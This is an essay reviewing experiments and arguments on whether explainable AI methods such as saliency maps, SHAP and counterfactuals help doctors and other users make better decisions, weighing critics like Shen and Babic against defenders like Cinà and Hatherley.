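# Whether explainable AI methods help people make better decisions

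## What explanations of AI outputs are meant to do for the person deciding

Explainable AI (XAI) comprises methods that give a person reasons for a model's output or an account of how the model works. Interest in these methods grew with black-box models, which people can run but whose route from input to output they cannot follow. Deep neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers, are the usual example. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on XAI. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits the programme with spurring innovation in the field. Much of the work rests on the hope that a person who can see what lies behind a model's output, such as a doctor, will be better able to judge whether to act on it. Researchers disagree about how far this hope holds,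 and at least one proposed design for medical AI leaves explanations out.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 113 radiologists in the United States checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Seven of the images showed lesions. For each image, the radiologists saw an AI model's score between 0 and 100, where a score below 90 signaled a suspected lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map marking the regions that most influenced the score. The researchers warned everyone that the model could be wrong, but didn't say how often. The radiologists typically spent about ten seconds on an image.

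Suppose the score is 60 and the radiologist has noticed nothing. If the heat map highlights a faint shadow behind a rib, she may look again and see something she missed. If it highlights a pacemaker wire instead, she has a reason to set the score aside. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed doctors who use a chest X-ray system in their practice described the heat map as useful for locating single abnormalities.

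### The main kinds of explanation

The heat map is a kind of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney injury after surgery at 30 percent. An attribution might show that a high creatinine reading added 12 percentage points, the patient's age added 6, and normal blood pressure subtracted 3. SHAP and LIME are two common ways to calculate these numbers. SHAP uses a method from game theory, and LIME fits a simple model around the single case. With text, the numbers usually become coloured highlights. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, highlighted the words in beer reviews that counted most towards a "positive" or "negative" verdict. With images, the features are pixels and the heat map is called a saliency map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging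 are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found attribution in 37 of the 51 medical imaging studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations.

A counterfactual explanation shows which small change to the input would have changed the output. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been $4,000 higher. For X-rays, the doctor compares the real image with an artificial version altered just enough to change the model's output.

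Other explanations show people examples that the AI considers similar. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI gave its answer along with four photographs of plates it had classed as similar. In one case, it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that anyone comparing the photographs could catch. Another version of the system instead listed the ingredients it had recognised.

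Written rationales give reasons for an answer in ordinary sentences. Bansal's team used rationales of at most two sentences for logic questions from the American law school admission test. They wrote or condensed these by hand because, in 2020, they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. Language models now do some of this work. For example, Gambetti and colleagues describe GutGPT, a 2024 system that turns predictions of gastrointestinal bleeding risk into a narrative.

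Most of these are post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after a black-box model has given its output. An inherently interpretable model needs no such procedure because it is simple enough for people to follow directly. The Centor score, which doctors have long used for strep throat, gives one point each for fever, a coating on the tonsils, tender swollen glands in the neck and the absence of a cough. A doctor who doubts the total can redo the sum and see which entry she disputes. Short decision trees and linear formulas can be checked in the same way. These models also provide a global explanation, meaning that they show the rule for every patient at once, while a saliency map is local and concerns only one image. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* cites a finding that physicians give both kinds of explanation: sometimes they explain how diagnosis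 of a disease works in general, and sometimes why a particular patient has received a diagnosis.

### Five purposes under one word

One reason people want explainable models is to help users accept them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 71 percent of intensive-care professionals doubted that AI could be used reliably in their decisions or were unsure. A hospital that has bought a system may hope that explanations will persuade such staff to accept it.

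Developers need explanations to debug their models. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that, on closer inspection, had a priest's visit among its strong predictors. The association is real, but the predictions would be less accurate in a hospital with different visiting customs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and artificially altered images to examine models that detected the disease on chest X-rays. Some of the models relied on the letter that marks the right side of the film, or on the patient's position, rather than the lungs.

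Auditors use the same explanation methods to check models for fairness, for instance to learn how a kidney model uses a patient's race. People affected by a decision may also be entitled to reasons. The EU's data protection regulation obliges organisations to inform people about automated decisions and the mechanisms behind them, though lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's AI Act focuses on the system's users instead. Its Article 13, as Abgrall and colleagues described it in 2024, calls for high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but sets no particular level of explainability.

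The remaining purpose is to improve the decision on the case at hand, which is what people claim when they say explainable AI helps people decide. Success at the other purposes is poor evidence for that claim. DeGrave's group could study whole collections of images with no patient waiting, whereas a radiologist has one image and perhaps ten seconds. A saliency map that is useless to the radiologist may still show a developer that the model is faulty, and a bank may owe a rejected applicant an explanation that would not have improved the loan officer's judgement. Sometimes the purposes conflict. Doctors' trust in a system increases adoption, but it can also lead a doctor to accept a wrong score.

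### Four conditions to compare

An experiment can measure how well decisions are made by the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's prediction, and the person with both the prediction and an explanation. The choice among these measurements matters, as an example with invented figures shows.

| Condition | Correct decisions (invented) |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% |
| AI alone | 85% |
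| Person with prediction | 80% |
| Person with prediction and explanation | 81% |

A study that compared only the conditions in the first and last rows would report a gain of 11 points from explainable AI, but 10 of those points came from the prediction alone and the explanation added 1. Only comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the explanation, because everything else the person sees is the same.

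It is easy to credit an explanation with an improvement that came from the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues' participants judged 46 percent of the plates correctly without help, 68 percent with the AI's answer and 74 percent with an explanation added. The explanation therefore accounts for 6 points of the 28-point rise, and even that estimate comes from small groups, with 18 people working unaided and 19 seeing the answer alone. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone earned a high income. On the income task, people who saw explained predictions clearly beat people without AI, but did not differ significantly from people who saw the prediction alone. The researchers note that without this last group, a reasonable reader would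 have drawn the wrong conclusion.

How much the prediction-only group sees also matters. Bansal and colleagues showed theirs the model's confidence along with its answer, which makes the test stricter. Someone who sees a confidence of 62 percent already has reason to be careful, so an explanation is worth showing only if it improves on that warning.

The AI-alone condition shows whether the person's involvement adds anything. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the invented table, the two together score 81 percent, which is better than the person's 70 but worse than the AI's 85, so on accuracy alone it would be best to remove the person. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern across the earlier studies they tabulated. In one of them, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 51 percent unaided and 75 percent with an AI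 and its explanations, while the AI scored 87 percent by itself.

The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to that of ordinary participants so that each had room to correct the other. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent, the AI alone scored 84 percent, and people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence scored 89 percent. The team therefore did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Explanations didn't contribute to this gain, since people who also saw highlighted words scored 88 percent. In other cases, an explanation can bring people's accuracy closer to the AI's, even though the AI would still do better without them. In courts and hospitals, law or ethics may require a human to decide regardless of who is more accurate, so the practical choice is whether to show the prediction with or without an explanation.

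The X-ray experiment covers three of the four conditions. Senoner and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions caught and the share of clear images passed as clear. Someone who called every image clear would be right 86 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent. Radiologists with the model's score alone reached 79.1 percent, those with the heat map 83.8 percent, and the model by itself 82.2 percent. The 4.7-point difference between the two groups of radiologists is a valid estimate of the heat map's contribution (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). But no group read the images unaided, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI helped the radiologists, or whether radiologists with the heat map did better than both the model alone and radiologists alone.

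### Why ratings of trust and understanding are not enough

Not every study measures how well people decide. Ud Din and colleagues found dedicated measures of decision-making or diagnostic accuracy in 34 of their 51 studies. Researchers often ask participants for their impressions instead. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviews a survey of pathologists and neuropathologists in which 70 percent agreed that explanations had raised their trust. Buçinca and colleagues had people rate statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" on a five-point scale, with similar items for helpfulness and understanding.

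Such answers record an attitude towards the tool, but greater trust improves decisions only where the tool is right. A pathologist who trusts a system more after seeing its explanations may have learned that it is sound or may only have found the display persuasive, and the rating is the same in both cases. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

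Buçinca's group also measured both ratings and accuracy in the same people. Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar plates, and 63 percent preferred the lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63 percent of the time with the similar plates and only 48 percent of the time with the lists. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the version that left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes. Low ratings can be misleading too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explainable AI support improved accuracy, even though clinicians reported less trust in the AI when it listed feature contributions than in the plain Centor score.

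Satisfaction and a sense of understanding are also poor measures of whether an explanation helps. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood AI outputs. The survey by Gambetti and colleagues includes a neurology study in which clinicians who found the system more explainable performed worse with it, and a cardiology study in which explanations raised confidence but changed no decisions. Even a doctor who understands exactly how a model reached its output can still not know whether the output is correct.

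Some researchers avoid questionnaires by having people use the explanation to predict what the AI will output. This measures behaviour, but not the relevant behaviour, because the task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. When Buçinca and colleagues set this prediction task, people did equally well with both kinds of explanation and preferred the kind that showed similar plates of food. People who had to judge the food themselves preferred the other kind.

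People's accounts of their own reasoning are no more reliable. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, of the participants who saw AI predictions and described how they had decided, 80 said they had relied on the data, without mentioning the AI, and only 16 said they had mainly followed the AI. Yet their accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of the predictions they saw.

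## The view that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient

In *Trust in AI*, Max Shen (2022) argues that seeing how an AI system reaches its outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. He found the view that it is necessary almost everywhere, including in Google's advice on good practice and the publications of NIST, the American standards agency. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device.

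Critics of explainable AI make three claims of increasing strength. The mildest is that people can judge and use a model without explanations. A stronger claim is that the explanations available today are too poor to act on, and the strongest is that explanations make decisions worse. Someone can accept the mildest claim and reject the other two. For example, a radiologist may not need a heat map to use a model but may still make better decisions with one.

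### Shen's argument

Shen treats an AI system as a tool. It turns inputs into outputs, and if nothing about the input changes, neither does the output. He therefore leaves out goodwill and integrity, which matter when people trust one another, and asks only how the tool will behave. People always trust a tool to do something in particular, and he calls this the contract. It consists of some tasks, a population of cases and a standard of success. A hospital's contract for an X-ray model might be that it catches at least 90 percent of the lung lesions among the hospital's own patients. Judging the model's trustworthiness then means estimating a probability:

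P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

Here f is the model, T the tasks, D the cases and B the available evidence. S, the standard of success, equals 1 if the model meets it and 0 if not.

Shen calls the evidence "behavior certificates". Each one pairs an observation with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Some require only knowledge of how developers built the model. For instance, a model trained on rotated pictures will probably treat a rotated picture much like the original. Others come from running the model, as when a tester finds that it does badly on a measure of fairness. Shen proposes grading certificates from one to five on correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof might get five for correctness but only one or two for relevance. Explanations can supply certificates too. In one of Shen's examples, a feature attribution shows that a model recognises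 chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, so the model will probably miss sauce without a spoon.

He then ranks how much access a person has to a model:

| Level | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does not know the model exists | Someone who sees adverts that an unknown system selected |
| 1 | The person knows of the model but can run it only in a limited way | A researcher using another group's model through a website that caps requests |
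| 2 | The person can run the model at will but cannot see inside | A user of Google Translate |
| 3 | The person can run the model at will and see how it decides | A developer with a short decision tree |

Level 3 covers both inherently interpretable models and black-box models with explanations, provided that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they report what the model in fact computed. Shen's case against the necessity of level 3 runs as follows:

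1. Judging whether to trust a model means estimating how likely it is to fulfil a contract.
2. This estimate requires only evidence about the model's behaviour.
3. A person who can run the model at will can gather such evidence for any task and any data.
4. Therefore, running the model at will is sufficient for judging trust, and seeing inside it is not necessary.

His case against sufficiency concerns someone who can see inside a model but cannot run it:

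1. This person has to predict the model's behaviour by reasoning about how it works.
2. Such reasoning becomes less reliable as models and contracts become more complex.
3. Where reasoning is unreliable, people need to observe what happens.
4. Therefore, on many real problems, seeing inside a model is not sufficient for trust, and running it is necessary.

Shen supports this point mainly with examples from software. Programmers may trust a few lines of code after reading them, but they test longer programs. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Drugs likewise have to go through trials, however good the theory behind them.

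The paper's title leaves the qualifier "on many real problems" out of the second conclusion. In the text, Shen grants that inspection can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. Even then, inspection has limits. A doctor can see what Centor score any patient would get, but somebody had to compare scores with laboratory tests to learn how well the scores predict strep throat.

Shen also admits that his imagined person is rare, because anyone who can see inside a model can almost always run it too. The second conclusion therefore has little bearing on explanations in hospitals, where they come with the output of a model that somebody has already run many times.

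### How far the argument reaches

The first conclusion follows easily because Shen defines trust as an expectation about behaviour. Anyone who thinks trust also requires reasons that a patient could challenge will reject this definition. Shen knows that some demands, such as ethical conduct, are hard to express as something a computer can measure, and that this leads other researchers to favour interpretability. He replies that people should work harder at expressing them, but until they succeed, nobody will be able to test some contracts.

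Testers who can run a model at will also need suitable cases to run it on. A hospital with plenty of labelled images from its own patients can measure performance directly. If the contract covers patients nobody has seen yet, testers have to infer the model's performance from other data. Shen describes how this went wrong with early medical models, whose developers tested them on one hospital's patients and concluded that they would work at another. A new disease or scanner can cause the same problem within a single hospital, because the same model then has to handle different cases.

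An explanation may help a tester predict failures that her test data can't reveal. A saliency map that highlights the letter at the edge of a chest X-ray suggests that the model will fail on films with different lettering, even if she has no such films. She could also learn this by masking the letter and running the model again, but she would first have to suspect that the model relied on it.

Shen accepts much of this. He writes that running a model can take "enormous effort" before trust is possible, that interpretability needs less data, and that it is especially good at revealing a model's limits. His conclusion is therefore about what is possible in principle, and explanations may still often be the easier way to find a fault.

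Judging a model trustworthy does not settle whether to rely on it in a particular case. A contract covers a whole population of cases, and a system that deserves trust over that population may fail on one of them. Shen himself mentions Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed after its pilots kept relying on the autopilot, a generally reliable system, when an altimeter had failed.

Shen doesn't expect users to do the testing either. He wants developers to prepare certificates and present them, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury. The radiologist with ten seconds per image would receive the developers' conclusions about the model along with its score for her patient. Shen's argument doesn't settle whether a heat map next to the score would help her. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study could use the AI's answers without explanations, but they did somewhat better when they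 had explanations.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have used and trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand it.

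*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London. Medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work, so London argues that it would be inconsistent to hold AI to a higher standard. He adds that a less accurate model would leave some patients' diseases undiagnosed and put other patients through needless tests. He concludes that where people know little about the underlying causes, they should not put explainability ahead of accuracy.

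A good explanation can even mislead. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because their theory of how the disease spreads implied that taking more tissue would save more lives. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic operations.

People rely on a system of testing instead of an explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu attribute trust in medicines to clinical trials and to the standing of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A doctor may know nothing about a drug's trials and still have good reason to prescribe it, because she knows that competent people examined them. Durán and Jongsma, whose view Buijsman also describes, similarly argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose recommended by a reliable system. But they require more than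 a high test score to call a system reliable. A model meant to detect criminals from photographs of faces would remain unreliable even with good test results, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for many medical AI systems, because they have not gone through the kind of trials that give people reason to trust paracetamol. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, report that most AI devices on the American market had entered by a route that requires a manufacturer to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

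Buijsman's main objection to the argument from accuracy is that a drug acts directly on the body, whereas a diagnostic model affects the patient only through what a doctor does with its output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. They scored 55.5 percent without the AI and 53.9 percent with it, because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. In another study, by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those who had an AI with 85 percent accuracy did worse than those whose AI had 75 percent accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort.

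These results show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, but not that explanations would close the gap. Critics of XAI can respond by testing the person and the model together, and Babic, Gerke and colleagues ask regulators to examine how a device performs "in the hands of its intended users". London's argument is stronger in this form, because it then compares a drug trial with a trial of decisions.

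### A prediction of death and a queue for organs

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu use two cases to show what "neither necessary nor sufficient" means. The first is loosely based on a palliative-care algorithm from Stanford University. A black-box model uses a patient's health records to estimate when she will die. Her doctor has to decide whether to tell her, which depends on her dignity, her autonomy and how the news would affect the rest of her life. The doctor could make that decision without knowing how the model arrived at the estimate, and knowing would not be enough to make it.

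In the second case, which is hypothetical, a model decides who receives scarce donor organs. The first 50 patients in the queue are White, in their fifties and in poor health. The next 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. One of them, Tom, is in place 57 and demands an explanation. LIME or SHAP could give him a list of features and numbers, but he could not tell from these whether his place is fair. To judge that, he needs moral reasons, such as how urgently each patient needs a kidney and how likely each transplant is to succeed.

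This view draws on a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason, but he lacks a good normative one because he puts other people at risk. On this view, post hoc explanations promise motivating reasons but fail to provide them, and people affected by a decision mostly want normative reasons, called justifications.

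To show that understanding is not sufficient for trust, proponents of this view describe an organ-allocation algorithm simple enough for anyone to understand. It weighs all the accepted factors correctly but also lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car, so nobody who understood it would trust it.

Both cases concern whether a use of AI is ethically acceptable, but a doctor also has to decide whether to believe the prediction before she considers telling the patient about it. If an explanation showed that the prediction depended on a diagnosis entered in the wrong patient's file, she would have good reason not to believe it.

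The red sports car example also supports explanation in one respect, because people distrust the algorithm when they can see its rule. The authors acknowledge in a note that understanding can be sufficient for distrust, and someone who has to catch a wrong output needs grounds for distrust. Critics can reply that outcomes reveal unfairness too. Krishnan, another philosopher Buijsman discusses, argues that comparing outcomes between groups is enough to detect discrimination. But this comparison would expose the rule about cars only if somebody had recorded which cars the patients drive.

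### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues base their criticism of post hoc explanations in health care on how the explanations are made. Developers first train a black-box model on patient data. They then use a second algorithm to find a simpler function that gives nearly the same outputs, fitting it to the black box's predictions rather than to the patients' actual outcomes. The doctor acts on the black box's prediction but reads reasons taken from the simpler function.

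The function used to explain a black box cannot match it perfectly, or the black box would be unnecessary. The reasons given may therefore differ from what produced the prediction. A doctor who takes them for the real reasons mistakenly thinks she understands the model better than before, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding."

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu illustrate the problem with Steve, whose bank has refused him a loan. LIME fits a linear model that would also have refused Steve and gives its weights as the explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a straight line can follow a curve only near one point.

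The argument doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models, where the explanation and the prediction come from the same function. Babic, Gerke and colleagues prefer such models for some purposes. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to ration dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for rules that everyone could know beforehand. Two of them, Babic and Cohen, also co-wrote *Justifiability and AI*, which supports interpretable models where developers can build them. Its statement that explainability is unnecessary for allocating organs is therefore best read as applying only to post hoc explanations.

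Critics also disagree about whether better methods could remove the problem. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) hold that the methods of the time cannot support decisions about individual patients, which leaves open that better methods might. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, however, consider post hoc explanation "doomed to fail" as a way of making models transparent.

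*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an approximate explanation can still be useful. A radiologist who looks again at a shadow because a heat map marked it doesn't need to understand how the neural network works. If the shadow is a lesion, she has made the right decision even if the map misrepresented the model's computation. The charge of "ersatz understanding" is serious against an explanation meant to help people understand the model, but weaker against one that only has to direct a doctor's attention to evidence she can check herself.

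### Validation and the single patient

The critics mainly propose validation in place of explanation, which means measuring a model's performance on new cases. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call for rigorous validation. Babic, Gerke and colleagues want well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. They also suggest letting users request the model's output for altered inputs, which would give a doctor some of the access that Shen reserves for level 2.

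However, validation measures a model's average accuracy, while a doctor has to decide whether to trust the model for one patient. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 90 of 100 X-rays. A radiologist who always follows it will also be right 90 times. To do better, she has to recognise some of the ten errors, but she can't use the average to find them because it is the same for every image.

More detailed validation helps. The testers might find that the model was right on 78 of the 80 images taken with the patient standing, but on only 12 of the 20 taken in bed. The radiologist then knows to be careful with images taken in bed, but she doesn't know which eight of the 20 are wrong. A confidence score for each image could narrow the search further if it matches how often the model is right. An explanation helps her if it separates some of the remaining errors from the correct answers.

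London's comparison gives the critics a partial answer. Drug trials also yield averages, and doctors routinely prescribe from them without knowing whether a particular patient will respond. But a patient who takes paracetamol soon notices whether the pain has gone, and the doctor can try something else. If a model misses a lesion, the error may go unnoticed for months, so a doctor using the model needs a warning at the time of the decision more than one prescribing a painkiller does.

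In a September 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that doctors need warnings when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data lacked patients like theirs. She would keep explanations for audits, in which specialists search a model for faults and biases. In asking for warnings, she concedes that good average accuracy is not enough.

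### The claim that explanations do harm

In the same talk, Ghassemi warned that explanations could lead doctors to trust wrong advice. Her own research compared how experts and non-experts use medical advice they believe comes from an AI. The experts rated this advice as less reliable than advice from a human, yet it influenced them just as much. Some doctors reached the right diagnosis only when the advice was right. Being suspicious of AI thus did little to protect these doctors from wrong advice, although the finding is about advice, not explanations.

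On explanations themselves, she cited *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an experiment in which people saw either a transparent model with its formula or a black-box model. Those who saw the formula were less likely to catch obvious errors. Shen cites the same research in warning that a model that looks understandable can give people a false sense of comfort. He also cites an older study of automation in which people trusted a system more once they knew why it had made mistakes, even when it didn't deserve the trust.

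Babic, Gerke and colleagues suggest that because people like stories, a doctor may combine a short list of reasons with what she already believes into an account that is persuasive but false. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. Doctors know that a priest's visit doesn't cause death in intensive care, but they might easily assume that a laboratory value correlated with death is a cause of it.

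Babic, Gerke and colleagues also argue that requiring explanations could lead to less accurate models. If regulators allowed only models that a simpler function can approximate well, developers might have to give up the most accurate models for images and genetic data. It is uncertain how much accuracy would be lost, since Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Adding a heat map to a model that a hospital already uses does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the map leaves its predictions unchanged.

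The evidence of harm also counts against transparent models, a remedy that some of the critics favour. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, for example, would prefer such a model for rationing dialysis machines. But seeing a model's real formula does not guarantee that people will check its results. The people who missed obvious errors had seen it, so a false account of the model cannot have misled them.

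None of this shows that explanations usually make decisions worse. In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists did better with the heat map than with the score alone. Shen presents overtrust as a reason to use explanations carefully and says it does not rule them out.

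## The view that decision-makers should get explanations

Defenders of explainable AI agree with its critics that post hoc explanations only approximate a black-box model, that people misread them, and that no explanation can replace testing. Some defenders think approximate explanations still help doctors. Others argue that hospitals need explanations to keep control of systems that have already passed their trials. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees with the critics about post hoc explanations, but she wants to replace black boxes with interpretable models. Another argument is that people affected by a decision have a right to know the reasons for it, whether or not giving reasons improves decisions.

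### Explanations that differ from the model's reasoning

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends post hoc explanations partly by comparing them to the reasons doctors give. A radiologist who says that a shadow is a tumour because its edge is ragged is probably not describing how her brain recognised it, but her colleagues still rely on her reasons. The paper also quotes the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that idealised models and thought experiments help scientists understand the world even though they are literally false.

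They expect explanations to give decision-makers functional understanding, a grasp of how a model's output depends on its input. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to a changed input. They argue that a doctor who can do this is better placed to decide how much weight to give the output. They also expect explanations to make decisions more accurate, citing the radiologists who did better with heat maps. Finally, explanations can help a doctor justify a decision if she combines them with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its future users.

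The evidence on how well explanations help people predict an AI's output is weaker support for giving decision-makers explanations than it seems. Buçinca and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's output equally well with different explanations, but some of those explanations protected them from the AI's mistakes better than others.

The comparison with experts also has limits. A colleague can ask the radiologist whether she would still suspect a tumour if an old scan showed the same shadow, and her answer will draw on the knowledge behind her diagnosis. She also knows that she may have to defend the diagnosis later. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes the effect of this expectation in law, where people who expect to give reasons decide more slowly and carefully and try to reach decisions they can defend to colleagues and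 reviewers. A heat map has no such effect on a neural network, because the network finishes its computation before the map exists.

Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a further difficulty in a note. A manager rejects an improvement to his organisation's equipment and says there is no money for it. This is true and a good reason, but he actually refuses because he fears what the change would do to his own role. Anyone who acted on his stated reason and found the money would still be refused. A doctor could be misled in the same way if a feature attribution linked a patient's high risk score to her creatinine when the model had relied on which ward she was in. The doctor might lower the creatinine and find that the score stayed high.

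The analogy therefore holds best when a doctor can check the evidence herself. It is weaker when she needs to know what the model will do next, or wants someone to be accountable for it. Institutional explanations partly provide this accountability, because developers and hospitals can answer questions and take responsibility.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can do harm. They cite experiments in which empty explanations raised trust about as much as genuine ones, and others in which explanations made people defer to the AI more or made the team perform worse. They reply that human explanations are often biased and cause overconfidence too, and they see no reason to hold post hoc explanations to a higher standard. To reduce these harms, they suggest that a system could make doctors record their own judgement before it shows its recommendation, or delay the recommendation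 by thirty seconds. That delay would quadruple the time per image for a radiologist who has ten seconds for each.

### Keeping control after validation

In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control over medical AI. By this they mean that doctors would carry out whatever a well-tested system recommends, with no way to engage with it or question it, and care would become less humane. They call XAI "our main tool" against this loss of control, but the 2025 journal version changes the phrase to "a useful tool".

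Their argument starts from how AI differs from other treatments. A model may work worse for some groups of patients, lose accuracy when its inputs change, or rely on associations that are not causal, and hospitals can quickly deploy it to large numbers of people. A trial covers particular patients during a particular period, so some of these faults will appear only afterwards. If doctors can see the reasons behind individual outputs, they can help monitor the model by noticing when those reasons make no medical sense and reporting the problem.

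Shen's examples of early medical models that did not carry over from one hospital to another support the premise that trials are not enough. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) contrasts such models with drugs, whose trial results often carry over to ordinary practice. It cites a model for diabetic eye disease that had surpassed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a Thai hospital because of poor lighting.

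Staff could notice that failure without any explanation. The argument is stronger for faults that leave the output looking normal. Suppose a laboratory starts to report creatinine in different units, and the new numbers wrongly raise a kidney model's risk scores. If the explanation lists creatinine as the top factor for a patient with healthy kidneys, the doctor has a clue that the score alone would not give her. But a hospital could also catch this fault by automatically checking whether the incoming numbers have shifted.

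Cinà and colleagues discuss seven criticisms of XAI and grant that most of them have some basis. They admit that noise or deliberate manipulation can corrupt explanations, but reply that every technology fails in some conditions and is still useful to people who know those conditions. For example, SHAP can be manipulated through artificial inputs unlike any real patient's data, so they recommend leaving such inputs out of the calculation. In the 2025 version, they add that developers should prefer a simple, transparent model whenever possible.

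They also admit that people readily believe explanations that confirm their existing opinions. But they argue that this is no reason to give up explanations, just as researchers' frequent misuse of p-values is no reason to give up significance tests. In their view, doctors need training, which European rules on medical devices already regulate. They give much the same answer to critics who think only developers and auditors should see explanations.

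They have less to offer on the lack of an agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, calling it a barrier and asking for more experiments. This concession weakens their appeal to training, because a course can hardly teach doctors which explanations to trust if nobody can yet tell good ones from bad.

Cinà and colleagues think that the doubts of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam about using explanations for individual patients apply mainly to images, such as those used in radiology. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place, since a single pixel means nothing. Each entry in a health record, however, has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that the model relied on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that is sensible, and she may distrust the prediction if the model treated a worrying laboratory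 result as harmless.

They argue that people who would rely on clinical trials instead of explanations don't have to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, often use unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. Explanations can help developers drop implausible models before a trial begins. The 2022 version of the paper claimed that the vast majority of models are dropped this way, while the later version says only that this may happen.

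The remaining criticism is that medicine should not lose accuracy for the sake of explanation. Cinà and colleagues want to decide this case by case, and they reject the comparison between AI and drugs that nobody understands. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine. Patients can take a pill without training, but only specialists may operate the machine, because it can fail in ways they have to control. This comparison only partly supports their view. A radiographer has to know when the machine gives bad images, but she can learn that from a list of its known faults, without an explanation of each image.

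Their practical conclusion is modest. Regulators should not prescribe any particular method, but could ask developers to justify the one they chose.

### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further than the critics of post hoc explanation by arguing that courts and hospitals should use models that people can follow directly. She writes that an explanatory model that agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that a person who cannot tell when it is wrong can trust neither model. She calls the common belief that directly understandable models are less accurate a myth.

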